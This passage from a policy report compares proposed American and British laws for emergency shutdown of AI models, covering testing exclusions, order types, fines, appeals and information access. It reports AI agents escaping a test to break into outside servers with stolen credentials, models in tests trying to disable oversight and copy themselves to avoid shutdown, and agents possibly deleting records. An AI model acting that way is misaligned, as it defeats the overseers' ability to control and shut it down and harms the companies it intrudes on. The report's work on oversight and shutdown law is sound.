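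Under the Kill Switch Act, an incident of any size can count as loss of control. Two hundred idle agents on somebody else's server could qualify if they had gone there in pursuit of an unintended goal. The dispute would be about whether the testing exclusion applied.

### The testing exclusion

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors used the Hugging Face attack to promote their bill. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release cites the attack and the Fable 5 episode, and claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". Press accounts mostly doubt that the attack would have triggered the emergency power. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event "wouldn't appear to trigger" it, because the agents were taking part in a structured test. Fox News says "probably not", while Anadolu Agency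 more cautiously says the attack would not necessarily have activated the law.

The mismatch probably arose because the sponsors wrote the exclusion before they knew about the case they would use to promote the bill. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

The claim about Fable 5 is doubtful too. The release refers to models with "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards are not on the list of covered incidents. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. But Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, so Anthropic could have relied on the testing exclusion in response.

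#### How far the exclusion extends

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. Agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the red-teaming ended when they escaped.

That argument doesn't cover "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, "other" structured testing presumably includes some done outside one. The developer could therefore accept that its agents had escaped and still claim the exclusion by arguing that its engineers had not ended the test.

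The government's best reply is that the exclusion covers events, not whole projects. On this reading, a break-in to a stranger's server happened outside the test, even if the test caused it. This reading is more sensible and fits what the sponsors said they wanted. But judges often give a sponsor's press release little weight, and in an emergency the homeland security secretary would have to act before any court had ruled on which reading is correct.

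#### Why a drafter would include it

Developers run safety tests to provoke dangerous behaviour. In Lieu's press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, says models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Without an exclusion for testing, each of those results could be a covered incident, which the developer would have to report to the government and for which it might face an order to suspend the model. Companies would have a strong reason to run fewer or gentler tests, and everyone would know less about what the models can do.

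The exclusion is therefore worth keeping in some form, but developers could abuse it as written. A company could describe a limited release to a few hundred customers as structured testing, and nothing in the bill clearly rules that out.

#### Possible repairs

Congress could copy a narrower exclusion from the FRONTIER Act. That bill requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exclusion works well for deception but badly for the July attack, because OpenAI could have said that its cyberattack test was meant to elicit breaking into computers.

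A better rule would end the exclusion when the system gains access to a computer, network or account whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test. This would cover both the July attack and the test scenario, but not a model that tries to escape and fails. Investigators could usually confirm the access from the victim's records, without relying on the developer's account of its intentions. The wording should require unauthorized access, because otherwise a test agent that loaded a public web page would trigger the law.

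A second change would apply the exclusion only if the developer had recorded the test's purpose, its boundaries and the machines involved before starting, so that companies couldn't call something a test after it went wrong. Most serious testing teams presumably keep such records already. The sponsors would have to make these changes in the definitions of both a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario, because the exclusion appears in each.

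A bill could also omit the exclusion entirely. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no such exclusion and expressly covers a developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't need one because its threshold is so high that an ordinary test result would almost never meet it. The Kill Switch Act sets no minimum harm for loss of control, so removing its exclusion would cause the problem the drafters wanted to avoid.

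### Updating triggers without leaving them open

A precise trigger will become outdated, perhaps within a year or two, while a vague one lets officials decide what counts as an emergency. The American texts deal with this mostly by allowing updates to who and what is covered. They include much less about updating the events that justify an order.

The Kill Switch Act fixes the list of covered incidents but requires the secretary to revise the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary must consider factors such as the burden on small businesses, the abilities of the systems and how developers release their weights. A revision could close the gap for companies with a new first product. The definitions will need regular revision anyway, because the bill measures computing power by its current price. As cloud computing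 gets cheaper, an unchanged model that once counted as a $100 million system could drop out of coverage.

The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but never lower them. This prevents the official from gradually extending the law to smaller companies. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a future model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations might be more dangerous than today's largest. The commerce secretary could not issue an emergency order against it until Congress amended the law. The bill also requires the official to set each threshold at a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, which may be impossible if the official can't lower it.

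Other laws and bills leave the decision to the legislature. Under California's SB 53, a state department recommends changes each year to the definitions of covered models and developers, according to Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the advanced systems that must undergo government testing. Congress would have to approve the new definition by joint resolution before it took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Leaving the decision to the legislature protects best against abuse, but it is slow, and a deadlocked Congress might approve nothing.

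A trigger could combine these approaches. The statute would set which harms count and how serious they must be, since those are political choices that should not change with each new model. An agency would publish the technical methods for judging whether a system poses such a harm and revise them as the science improved. The FRONTIER Act contains a version of this. If the commerce secretary has published methods that bear on a finding, officials must apply them in a written assessment before the secretary makes that finding. The law's meaning stays the same while the evidence behind a finding improves, and a company can see in advance how officials will judge its model. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish any methods, so Congress should add a deadline for publishing them.

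Some dangers will fit no listed trigger, so a minister or secretary could add new triggers by regulation. Each would lapse after a short period, such as 60 days, unless the legislature approved it. Britain could do this easily, since ministers can already extend the Civil Contingencies Act's list of protected services if both Houses agree. In the United States, Congress would have to approve the addition by passing a law, which the president could veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give itself a power to cancel executive decisions without going through that process. An automatic expiry date avoids much of the difficulty, because the new trigger lapses if Congress does nothing.

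Officials might write a temporary trigger to fit one company they already wanted to stop. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the regulation to describe a type of event and apply to every developer, and by requiring officials to publish their reasons. In a real emergency, the case that prompted the rule might still be the only one it covered, so even a general rule would look much like an order against a single company.

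## Who decides, what can be ordered, and how orders are reviewed and ended

Both American bills leave the decision to one cabinet secretary, who must consult other officials but can overrule them. They differ most in how an order ends. The FRONTIER Act sets time limits and requires the secretary to state in advance the conditions for lifting an order, while an order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date. Neither bill would let officials give orders to a cloud firm that found escaped agents on its servers, but Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain would allow such orders to data centres there.

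### Who decides and who advises

Under the U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary acts through the director of CISA and must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary doesn't need their agreement, and nobody has to publish their advice. CISA's staff could help trace agents across company networks, but judging whether a model was pursuing an unintended goal takes different expertise. The bill gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, so the Center's opinion would count only if the commerce secretary passed it on.

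The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary decide, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose agreement isn't required. The secretary also appoints the under secretary, who may therefore be reluctant to object. A final order needs a written finding, and a technical assessment if the secretary has published methods for making one. A provisional order needs neither. These details may change, because Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and, as Broadband Breakfast reports, had released a new summary but no new text.

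The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the under secretary. If the verifier concludes that a model's safeguards are so poor that they create an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. Its warning would be valuable because it can see the developer's records. But the developer picks the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to avoid raising alarms. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes annual federal reports on whether these bodies are independent of the AI industry.

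In Britain, Sobel's amendment would give the power to a Secretary of State, and Computer Weekly mentions no adviser. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, has also drafted a much broader law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would let the Home Secretary issue an "emergency direction" if an AI system's skill at hacking, for example, threatened national security. The Home Secretary would not have to consult anyone, including the AI Security Institute, but the direction would have to set out the evidence behind it. Ministers could delegate enforcement to another public authority, perhaps the Institute.

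A good argument for naming one decision-maker is that a power belonging to everyone can go unused because each person leaves it to somebody else. Perez recounts how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. The American bills avoid sharing the power this way, but they create no duty to decide. Even after a verifier's referral, the commerce secretary could do nothing and give no reason.

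Giving the technical adviser a veto would slow the first order and might block it. It would be better to let the secretary act alone for a few days and then require the adviser's written opinion before the order could continue. If the secretary had to publish that opinion, with the sensitive parts removed, a court could test the decision against it.

### From blocking accounts to closing a data centre

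The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency also lists gentler measures, such as disabling a single capability, but the secretary would only have to consider these when writing the rules, so a company might be unable to carry them out quickly.

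An order can go beyond the four abilities, and the list of measures it "may include" is not exhaustive, but the order must be proportionate to the incident. The company carries out the order itself, and Homeland Security gets no direct access to its servers. The company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order might affect them.

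The FRONTIER Act has no such list. The secretary may restrict all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use, and can limit an order to particular people, purposes or ways of accessing the model. An order could also apply only while certain safeguards are missing. In the test scenario, the secretary could forbid the developer from running unattended agents while letting a hospital keep using the model to summarise records. That would be far more precise than the order to Anthropic in June.

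| Order | What it would do to the escaped agents | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Cut off agents that use the test's own accounts | Agents that have stolen or opened other accounts |
| Disable a capability | Make the model refuse hacking tasks, for example | Agents that break those tasks into harmless-looking steps |
| Reduce computing power | Slow them down and give investigators time | The agents keep working, and customers' service slows too |
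| Revert to an earlier version | Leave them running on a weaker model | Anything that the earlier model can also do |
| Stop the service | Halt every agent that needs the hosted model for its next step | Programs already running elsewhere, and copied weights |
| Close a data centre | Halt everything in that building | Copies in other buildings |

Blocking accounts is the obvious first step because it hardly affects anyone else, but it may not be enough. According to Anadolu Agency, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and agents with a stock of those could return through another account. Disabling a capability would also affect defenders, who use the same hacking skills to find flaws in their own systems. Going back to an earlier version makes most sense if only the new model behaves badly, and it lets customers keep some service.

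Officials probably wouldn't know at first whether the agents had copied the weights. Briefly stopping the whole service could help them find out. If agents on the English server kept reasoning and choosing new actions while the developer's model was off, they would have to be running on a copy or on another company's model. Stopping the service for an hour would cost the developer in the scenario about $1.4 million in revenue. The test could miss a copy, however, because the agents using it might be idle during that hour.

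Closing a data centre is the least targeted measure and could destroy evidence, because cutting the power erases whatever a computer holds only in working memory, which may include the agents' current instructions. If the English firm could identify the affected machines, disconnecting them from the network would contain the agents and leave the memory intact.

### Orders to the companies that own the machines

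Perez would let officials give emergency orders to the companies that run the infrastructure, because a developer cannot switch off copies of its AI system on somebody else's servers.

The American bills mostly lack this power. The Kill Switch Act allows orders only to companies that offer the AI system to others and pass the bill's revenue test. That could include a cloud company that resells a popular model, but not a firm whose servers the agents had only broken into. If the other cloud firm in the test scenario were American, Homeland Security could not use this bill to order it to disconnect any machines.

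An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. That could include the developer's cloud provider if the developer defied the order and the provider knowingly kept running the model. Officials could send the provider a copy of the order and warn that it too faced penalties, which might work better than fining the developer. The wording wouldn't cover the victim of a break-in. The order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by adjusting the model and renaming it.

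Sobel's amendment comes closest to what Perez wants because it covers data centres directly. ControlAI's emergency direction can be issued only to a person who develops or operates the dangerous system, and the English cloud firm could reasonably deny doing either.

A victim like the English firm would usually cooperate without an order. An infrastructure order would matter more when a provider feared that its customers would sue, or when agents had rented machines under a false name and the provider did not believe the warning. The order would still depend on good information, because a provider can see who rents a machine and how much data it sends, but often not which program it is running.

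*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines technical measures that would let governments coordinate a halt to dangerous AI development and deployment. Such a halt could deal with copies of an AI system in several countries at once, but governments would have to build the capability long before they needed it.

### Building and rehearsing a shutdown

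Legislators required companies to make their machines stoppable long before AI. Perez cites an 1893 law in which Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes, so that a train's engineer "can control its speed". He wants a similar duty for everyone who can halt an AI agent, including cloud providers as well as developers. Because an attempt to stop an agent may still fail, he also recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

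Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the Kill Switch Act on the grounds that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The bill would require Homeland Security to issue a rule on this shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment. CISA would have another 90 days to publish voluntary standards on how to carry out a shutdown, so companies could have to comply with the rule before they had the guidance.

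The bill does not require drills. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception seems to cover emergency orders as well as routine duties, so a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during the test scenario could take almost a month to repair it without owing a fine. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the exception.

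Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason he fears that a federal standard would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirements and going no further. This is a fair criticism of a rule that doesn't require testing, because a company could keep a shutdown procedure on file for years and learn only in a crisis that it didn't work. But it is an argument for drills at least as much as for having no rule. Reason also compares the bill to the years of approvals that American drone companies faced, which is a weaker criticism because the bill requires no approval before a company releases a model.

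Sobel's amendment would require British data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly. ControlAI proposes that the government rehearse its own response plans every six months. The FRONTIER Act does not specifically require developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism, although large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they would respond to incidents. Each emergency order would have to include a timetable for compliance, and a developer without a tested mechanism could truthfully say that it needed more time.

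OpenAI's difficulty in July was recognising its own agents, so a useful drill would test that as well as the off switch. It could give a developer some records from a supposed victim and time how long it took to find the matching agents.

### Whether the fines would deter a rich developer

The Kill Switch Act allows a fine of up to $20 million for each day a company defies an emergency order, and $2 million a day for other violations. The FRONTIER Act allows $10 million a day for defying an order. These are fixed sums, so they hurt small developers much more than large ones.

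| Yearly revenue from the model | Revenue per day | $20 million fine as a multiple of daily revenue | $10 million fine as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the Kill Switch Act's minimum | $1.4 million | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $12 billion, as in the test scenario | $33 million | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $30 billion | $82 million | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model earns more each day than the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine. For the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine, the threshold is $3.65 billion a year.

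Revenue overstates what a company gains by refusing, though, because running a model costs money. If the developer in the test scenario spent 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on running its model, it would gain about $13 million a day by refusing. The $20 million fine would then deter it, but the $10 million fine still would not. However, the homeland security secretary can impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider any good-faith efforts to comply. A developer could reasonably expect to pay less than the maximum, and to pay it months later.

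Companies and their executives have more to fear from other sanctions. Both bills let the government ask a court to order compliance. A company that disobeyed the court would be in contempt, and judges can keep raising the fine for contempt until the company complies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court must issue that order once the government shows a violation, and the developer cannot use the case to argue that a final emergency order was invalid. The Act also sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to. An executive might accept a $10 million daily fine as a business expense but would be much less willing to risk prison. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty.

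Under ControlAI's draft bill, ignoring an emergency direction carries up to two years in prison, an uncapped fine, or both. The heaviest penalties are for developing or running a superintelligent system, for which a company could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is higher, plus a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For the developer in the scenario, the maximum fines would be $1.2 billion and about $1.6 million a day. But the draft doesn't cover activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a developer that refused to switch off a model in an American data centre might commit no British offence.

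Congress could keep the fine proportionate by tying it to the daily revenue from the model under the order. The fine would have to be close to 100% of that revenue to outweigh the gains from defiance for every developer, regardless of its wealth or how little its model cost to run. If Congress thought this excessive, it could rely on prison terms and orders to the cloud provider instead.

### Challenging an order

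| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Sobel's amendment, per Computer Weekly | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the order | Silent | Required, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | As much as possible | Silent |
| Reconsideration | Petition within 48 hours; answer within 5 days | Request a hearing within 10 days; decision within 30 more | Not reported | Silent |
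| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order | High Court | Silent |
| Expiry | Silent | At most 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | Not reported | At most 6 months, renewable |
| Restart | Silent | The order must state the conditions for lifting it | Mitigation measures and incident monitoring first | Silent |

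Under the Kill Switch Act, a petition for reconsideration goes to the secretary who issued the order and does not suspend it. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company can apparently go to the appeals court on the first day, without waiting for that answer, and ask the judges to suspend the order while they review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court.

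The FRONTIER Act gives developers a better hearing but slower access to a court. The secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic had no comparable protections in June. However, the secretary may choose the hearing officer. Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer claims that the statute itself is unconstitutional.

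If the commerce secretary had used a provisional order against Anthropic on 12 June, it could have lasted until 27 July. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing at once, the decision might not have come until 12 July. The government actually lifted its restrictions on 30 June, so the dispute could have ended without a judge examining the evidence. The secretary would have had to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have had to publish it. A complete 45-day shutdown would cost the developer in the test scenario about $1.5 billion in revenue.

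Anthropic's draft would go to the other extreme: the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model. In the test scenario, the government's lawyers would have little more to show the judge than the developer's first report. California's proposal for an immediate halt pending judicial review is more practical, if the review comes within days. Congress could borrow the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules and let a court suspend a provisional order after a week if the government still couldn't support it.

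British law would fill some of the gaps in ControlAI's draft. Even where an Act provides no appeal, a company can usually seek judicial review in the High Court. It can also ask the court to suspend the decision during the review, although judges tend to be cautious about this when a minister cites national security.

### Ending an order and restarting the model

An order that was right on the first day may be unnecessary three months later. By then, the Kill Switch Act's deadline for going to court, 60 days from the date of the order, would have passed. The company could still ask the secretary to withdraw the order, but the bill sets no standard or deadline for the decision.

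Expiry dates shift that burden to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, but only with a new written finding based on current facts. The secretary also cannot issue successive provisional orders on the same facts to avoid the hearing. ControlAI's six-month limit is much looser. The Home Secretary would have to review the direction and give Parliament reasons before renewing it, but six months is a long time for a frontier developer to be without its best model.

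The FRONTIER Act's rules on restarting are the most complete of the four. The secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the stated conditions or the imminent danger has passed. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. In the test scenario, the conditions might be that both cloud firms have searched their servers and found no remaining agents, and that the developer has closed the agents' escape route. The secretary could restore the service to hospitals first, then to ordinary customers, and allow unattended agents last.

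Sobel would require mitigation and monitoring before a data centre resumes operating. This is sensible, but if the fault lies in a customer's model, the duty falls on the wrong company, because the operator can improve its monitoring but can't retrain the model.

### Whether officials could avoid the safeguards

The Kill Switch Act would leave export-control letters and other existing powers available. The FRONTIER Act would replace existing emergency powers for imminent catastrophic risks. Its own section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of such a risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once.

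Because the clause depends on the government's stated reason, officials could avoid it by giving a different one. A commerce secretary could say that an order was meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, or to deal with a danger well short of a catastrophe. The developer would then have to prove that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Claiming a lesser danger would still let the secretary send a private letter with no end date, without the written reasons, hearing and time limits required for a claim that a model might kill thousands.

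## Powers to obtain information and inspect AI systems in an emergency

Neither of the main American bills would clearly get officials the developer's activity logs on the first day of the test scenario. Both require companies to report incidents, but the reports can arrive days later, and inspections under the AI Kill Switch Act come after officials have issued an order. The Defense Production Act is weak as a shutdown power, but it may be more useful here because it lets the president demand records and inspect premises.

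Perez describes the underlying problem as an "epistemic conundrum" in which the company that knows a model best also has legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep it running. A business that rents a hosted model cannot inspect it, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to do so. In aviation, by contrast, airlines employ engineers who can question a manufacturer's account, and independent investigators examine crashes.

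### What officials would need in the first hours

| Question | Who can answer it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version are the agents using? | The developer | An order naming the wrong version leaves them running |
| Where are copies running? | The developer and the cloud firms, each for its own machines | It determines who should receive an order |
| What have the agents done? | The developer and the owners of the servers they entered | It shows whether the danger is growing |
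| Who has access? | The developer | Officials need to know which accounts and passwords to block |
| Which safeguards were off? | The developer | If only the test lacked safeguards, ordinary customers may be able to keep the model |
| What would a shutdown break? | The developer's customers, and the businesses they supply | Hospitals may need time to move to a backup |

The English cloud firm in the test scenario could supply part of the evidence. Its records might show which programs the agents started and which other machines they contacted, while the developer's logs would show the agents' requests to the model and its responses. If the agents on the English server kept taking new actions that matched no request in the developer's logs, they might be running on a copied model. Comparing the two sets of records would cost much less than shutting down the whole service to find out.

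The effects of shutting down a model are harder to establish. A developer knows who its customers are but often doesn't know what they use the model for. A hospital might buy a records program from a software company without knowing that the program depends on the model.

Cutting the power can destroy evidence, and Perez warns that an agent may also be able to alter or delete any records it can reach. He therefore recommends keeping essential records where agents have no access. Among the laws he surveyed, a set of Chinese rules on human-like AI services at least requires providers to store the relevant records if they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat.

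### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An official with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its answers, as a customer does, but cannot see inside it. This access takes minutes to set up and can settle a narrow question within hours, such as whether a reported jailbreak works. Checking Amazon's claim about Fable 5 probably required nothing more. But failing to get a dangerous answer doesn't prove that the model can't give one, and querying the public service doesn't show what escaped agents have already done.

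Grey-box access adds some internal data, which might include activity logs, the hidden instructions that a developer gives its model, the model's written reasoning, and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A developer with searchable logs could probably produce a record of one agent's recent activity within an hour or two, but understanding what hundreds of agents did takes much longer. Outside researchers published their analysis of the July attack five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role.

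White-box access covers a model's weights and internal calculations. It lets investigators trace how small changes to a request alter the answer, or retrain a copy of the model to bring out abilities that are normally hidden. This work requires specialists and powerful computers, and is likely to take days or weeks.

If the English firm finds an enormous file that looks like a model, the developer can use the weights to help it check quickly whether the file is a copy. The developer sends the firm a checksum of the weights, which is a short code calculated from their contents, and the firm calculates the checksum of the file it found. If the two match, the file is almost certainly an exact copy, and the developer has not had to hand over the weights. If they differ, the file could still be an altered or compressed copy.

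In the first hours of an emergency, logs are more useful to officials than the model's weights. White-box access helps more later, when officials have to decide whether the developer has fixed the model and can restart it.

### Apollo Research's incident regime

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for combining reports with access. Ortega wrote it for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

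Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the release does not threaten national security. A broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, would rest on narrower ones. One might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Test results would support each narrow claim. In one such test, researchers check whether novices who use the model are any better at finding flaws than novices without it.

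The developer would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in the case, even if it has harmed nobody. Ortega borrows this approach from other dangerous industries. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Ortega thinks his definition is easier to apply than the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. A developer's night staff may not include a water systems expert who can judge whether an attack on a treatment plant could plausibly cause serious harm, but they can check whether the attack contradicts one of the company's claims.

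The developer would have 24 hours from discovering the incident to tell a government agency what had happened, what the effects were and what it had done so far. The agency would coordinate containment. After the immediate danger had passed, it could investigate the cause and make every relevant developer improve its precautions.

In Ortega's worked example, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. The developer blocks the attacker and reports the incident after six hours. The agency warns the grid's operators and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later, it obtains the full log of the attacker's requests, including the model's reasoning, and discovers a new jailbreak. Its investigators use next-word probabilities to find which parts of the request defeated the safeguards. They then use white-box access to generate similar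 attacks, and the agency makes developers test future models against them. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a shorter account of the plan, describes the access involved as "grey-box and some white-box access".

The reporting rule would work well in the test scenario. A developer that had claimed it could control its agents would have to report their escape within a day, and no one would need to argue about how much damage the agents might do. But officials would get deeper access only after containment, so they would have little more than the first short report when deciding whether to order a shutdown. It would be better to let the agency demand logs as soon as that report arrived.

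Developers could reduce the number of reportable incidents by claiming less, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case to check that it makes the necessary broad claims. He does not specify how hard a company must look for incidents. This is a larger gap, because the 24 hours start only when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took four days to recognise its own agents. The plan also covers only publicly released models, so a company could test a more dangerous unreleased model without filing anything. Ortega says that the plan could be extended to models a company uses internally.

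Even full access would leave some questions unanswered. Ortega accepts that researchers cannot yet look inside a model and reliably explain why it gave a particular answer.

### Routine reports and emergency demands

Most of the proposals handle routine reporting much better than emergency demands for information. Companies send routine reports on a schedule or after a listed event, and officials use them to spot patterns and improve the rules. In an emergency demand, an official asks a specific company for specific records and needs them within hours.

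| Law or proposal | Deadline for the first report | What officials can demand or inspect | Logs on the first day of the test scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's regime | 24 hours after discovery | Documents, logs and access to the model, after containment | No, only a short report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Audits, operating data and on-site inspection, after an order; possibly subpoenas | Doubtful |
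| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Verifiers' reports and the material behind them | Doubtful |
| British cyber bill, as introduced | 24 hours, from the cloud firm | Information from the companies it regulates | Perhaps the cloud firm's, but not the developer's |
| Defense Production Act | None in the Act itself | Reports, records, premises and sworn testimony | Arguable |

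#### The American bills

The Kill Switch Act sets a 15-day reporting deadline, according to Tom's Hardware. If the period had run from the day OpenAI traced the July attack to its own test, the company could have waited another two weeks before telling the government. The deadline makes more sense given the sponsors' purpose, since the Office of Congressman Lieu says the bill requires reports and forensic records "so we actually learn from failures".

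The draft for the U.S. House of Representatives requires a company to confirm that it has carried out an emergency order. CISA must then verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is a good check on a company that falsely claims to have switched off a model, but it cannot help the secretary decide whether to issue the order. The duty to preserve weights and operating data also applies only after a company has received an order. It would be safer to start that duty when the company discovers the incident.

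According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the agency could also subpoena documents and testimony. The site describes the bill's fines and review deadlines correctly, so it may well be right about subpoenas too. But the agency couldn't count on getting information the same day, because if a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, an American agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it.

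The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they have good reason to believe that one has happened. Loss of control counts regardless of how much harm it causes, so the developer in the test scenario would have to report the escape even if the commerce secretary could not yet show a danger large enough for an emergency order. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours, but to a law enforcement agency and not to the commerce secretary, who would issue any order. Congress should require developers to send the 24-hour report to both.

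Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, so a victim like Hugging Face would not have to wait for the developer to report. Large developers would have to give the government three named contacts, which would save time at night or on a holiday.

The bill gives the most access to the private verifiers that the largest developers must hire. They can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. Officials can request the material a verifier's report is based on and, after an incident, require an extra assessment, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The section on emergency orders grants no power to inspect or subpoena. A developer that denied its verifier access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, about 3% of what the developer in the scenario earns in a day.

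#### Britain's cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, requires essential services, cloud firms and data centres to report incidents, with a first notification due within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. In the test scenario, the English cloud firm would make the report if the incident was serious enough to require one.

PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, told Parliament that the criteria for a serious incident focus on scale, such as how many users it affects and for how long, so a small failure of a new and worrying kind might not qualify. The group also objected that the bill had no route for reports to reach the AI Security Institute. It proposed counting new kinds of failure that involve machine learning as serious incidents, and sharing technical details with the Institute within 72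 hours. Both changes would cost little, although 72 hours is too slow for an emergency. In October, ministers proposed a clause on inspecting AI companies that goes much further than either change.

#### Using people who already know the system

Perez would give a larger role to the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI. Under EU law, they must report a serious incident to the provider first and the authorities afterwards. He wants them to report to both at once and to have access to the provider's records of how it tested the system. He also proposes that when a user submits credible evidence, the authority must evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

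He also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and safety arguments and to challenge the findings. The EU's scientific panel can alert the authorities to a dangerous general-purpose model, but only the Commission can compel access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, although Perez points out that this access would rest on contract, not law. Such evaluators could be very useful in an emergency because they would already have accounts and know where the logs were. A statute would have to protect their right to talk to officials.

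#### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Act to require AI developers to report on their training plans, the security of their model weights, and their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

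The section isn't limited to routine reports like those. A president could use it to send the developer in the test scenario a single urgent demand for information, justified by the need to protect critical infrastructure. Officials would first have to define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no other agency already had adequate data. The developer could reply that its escaped agents had nothing to do with national defence. Wilful refusal carries the same penalty as disobeying a Title I order, which is a small fine and possibly a year in prison. The government couldn't use the section if Congress let the Act lapse.

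An express power to demand records on reasonable suspicion would settle the matter. Korea's AI law is a partial precedent because it lets the minister demand data on suspicion that a company has broken certain safety duties. The July attack is a good reason to let officials demand records from any company whose records might reveal an attack's source.

### Objections to compelled access

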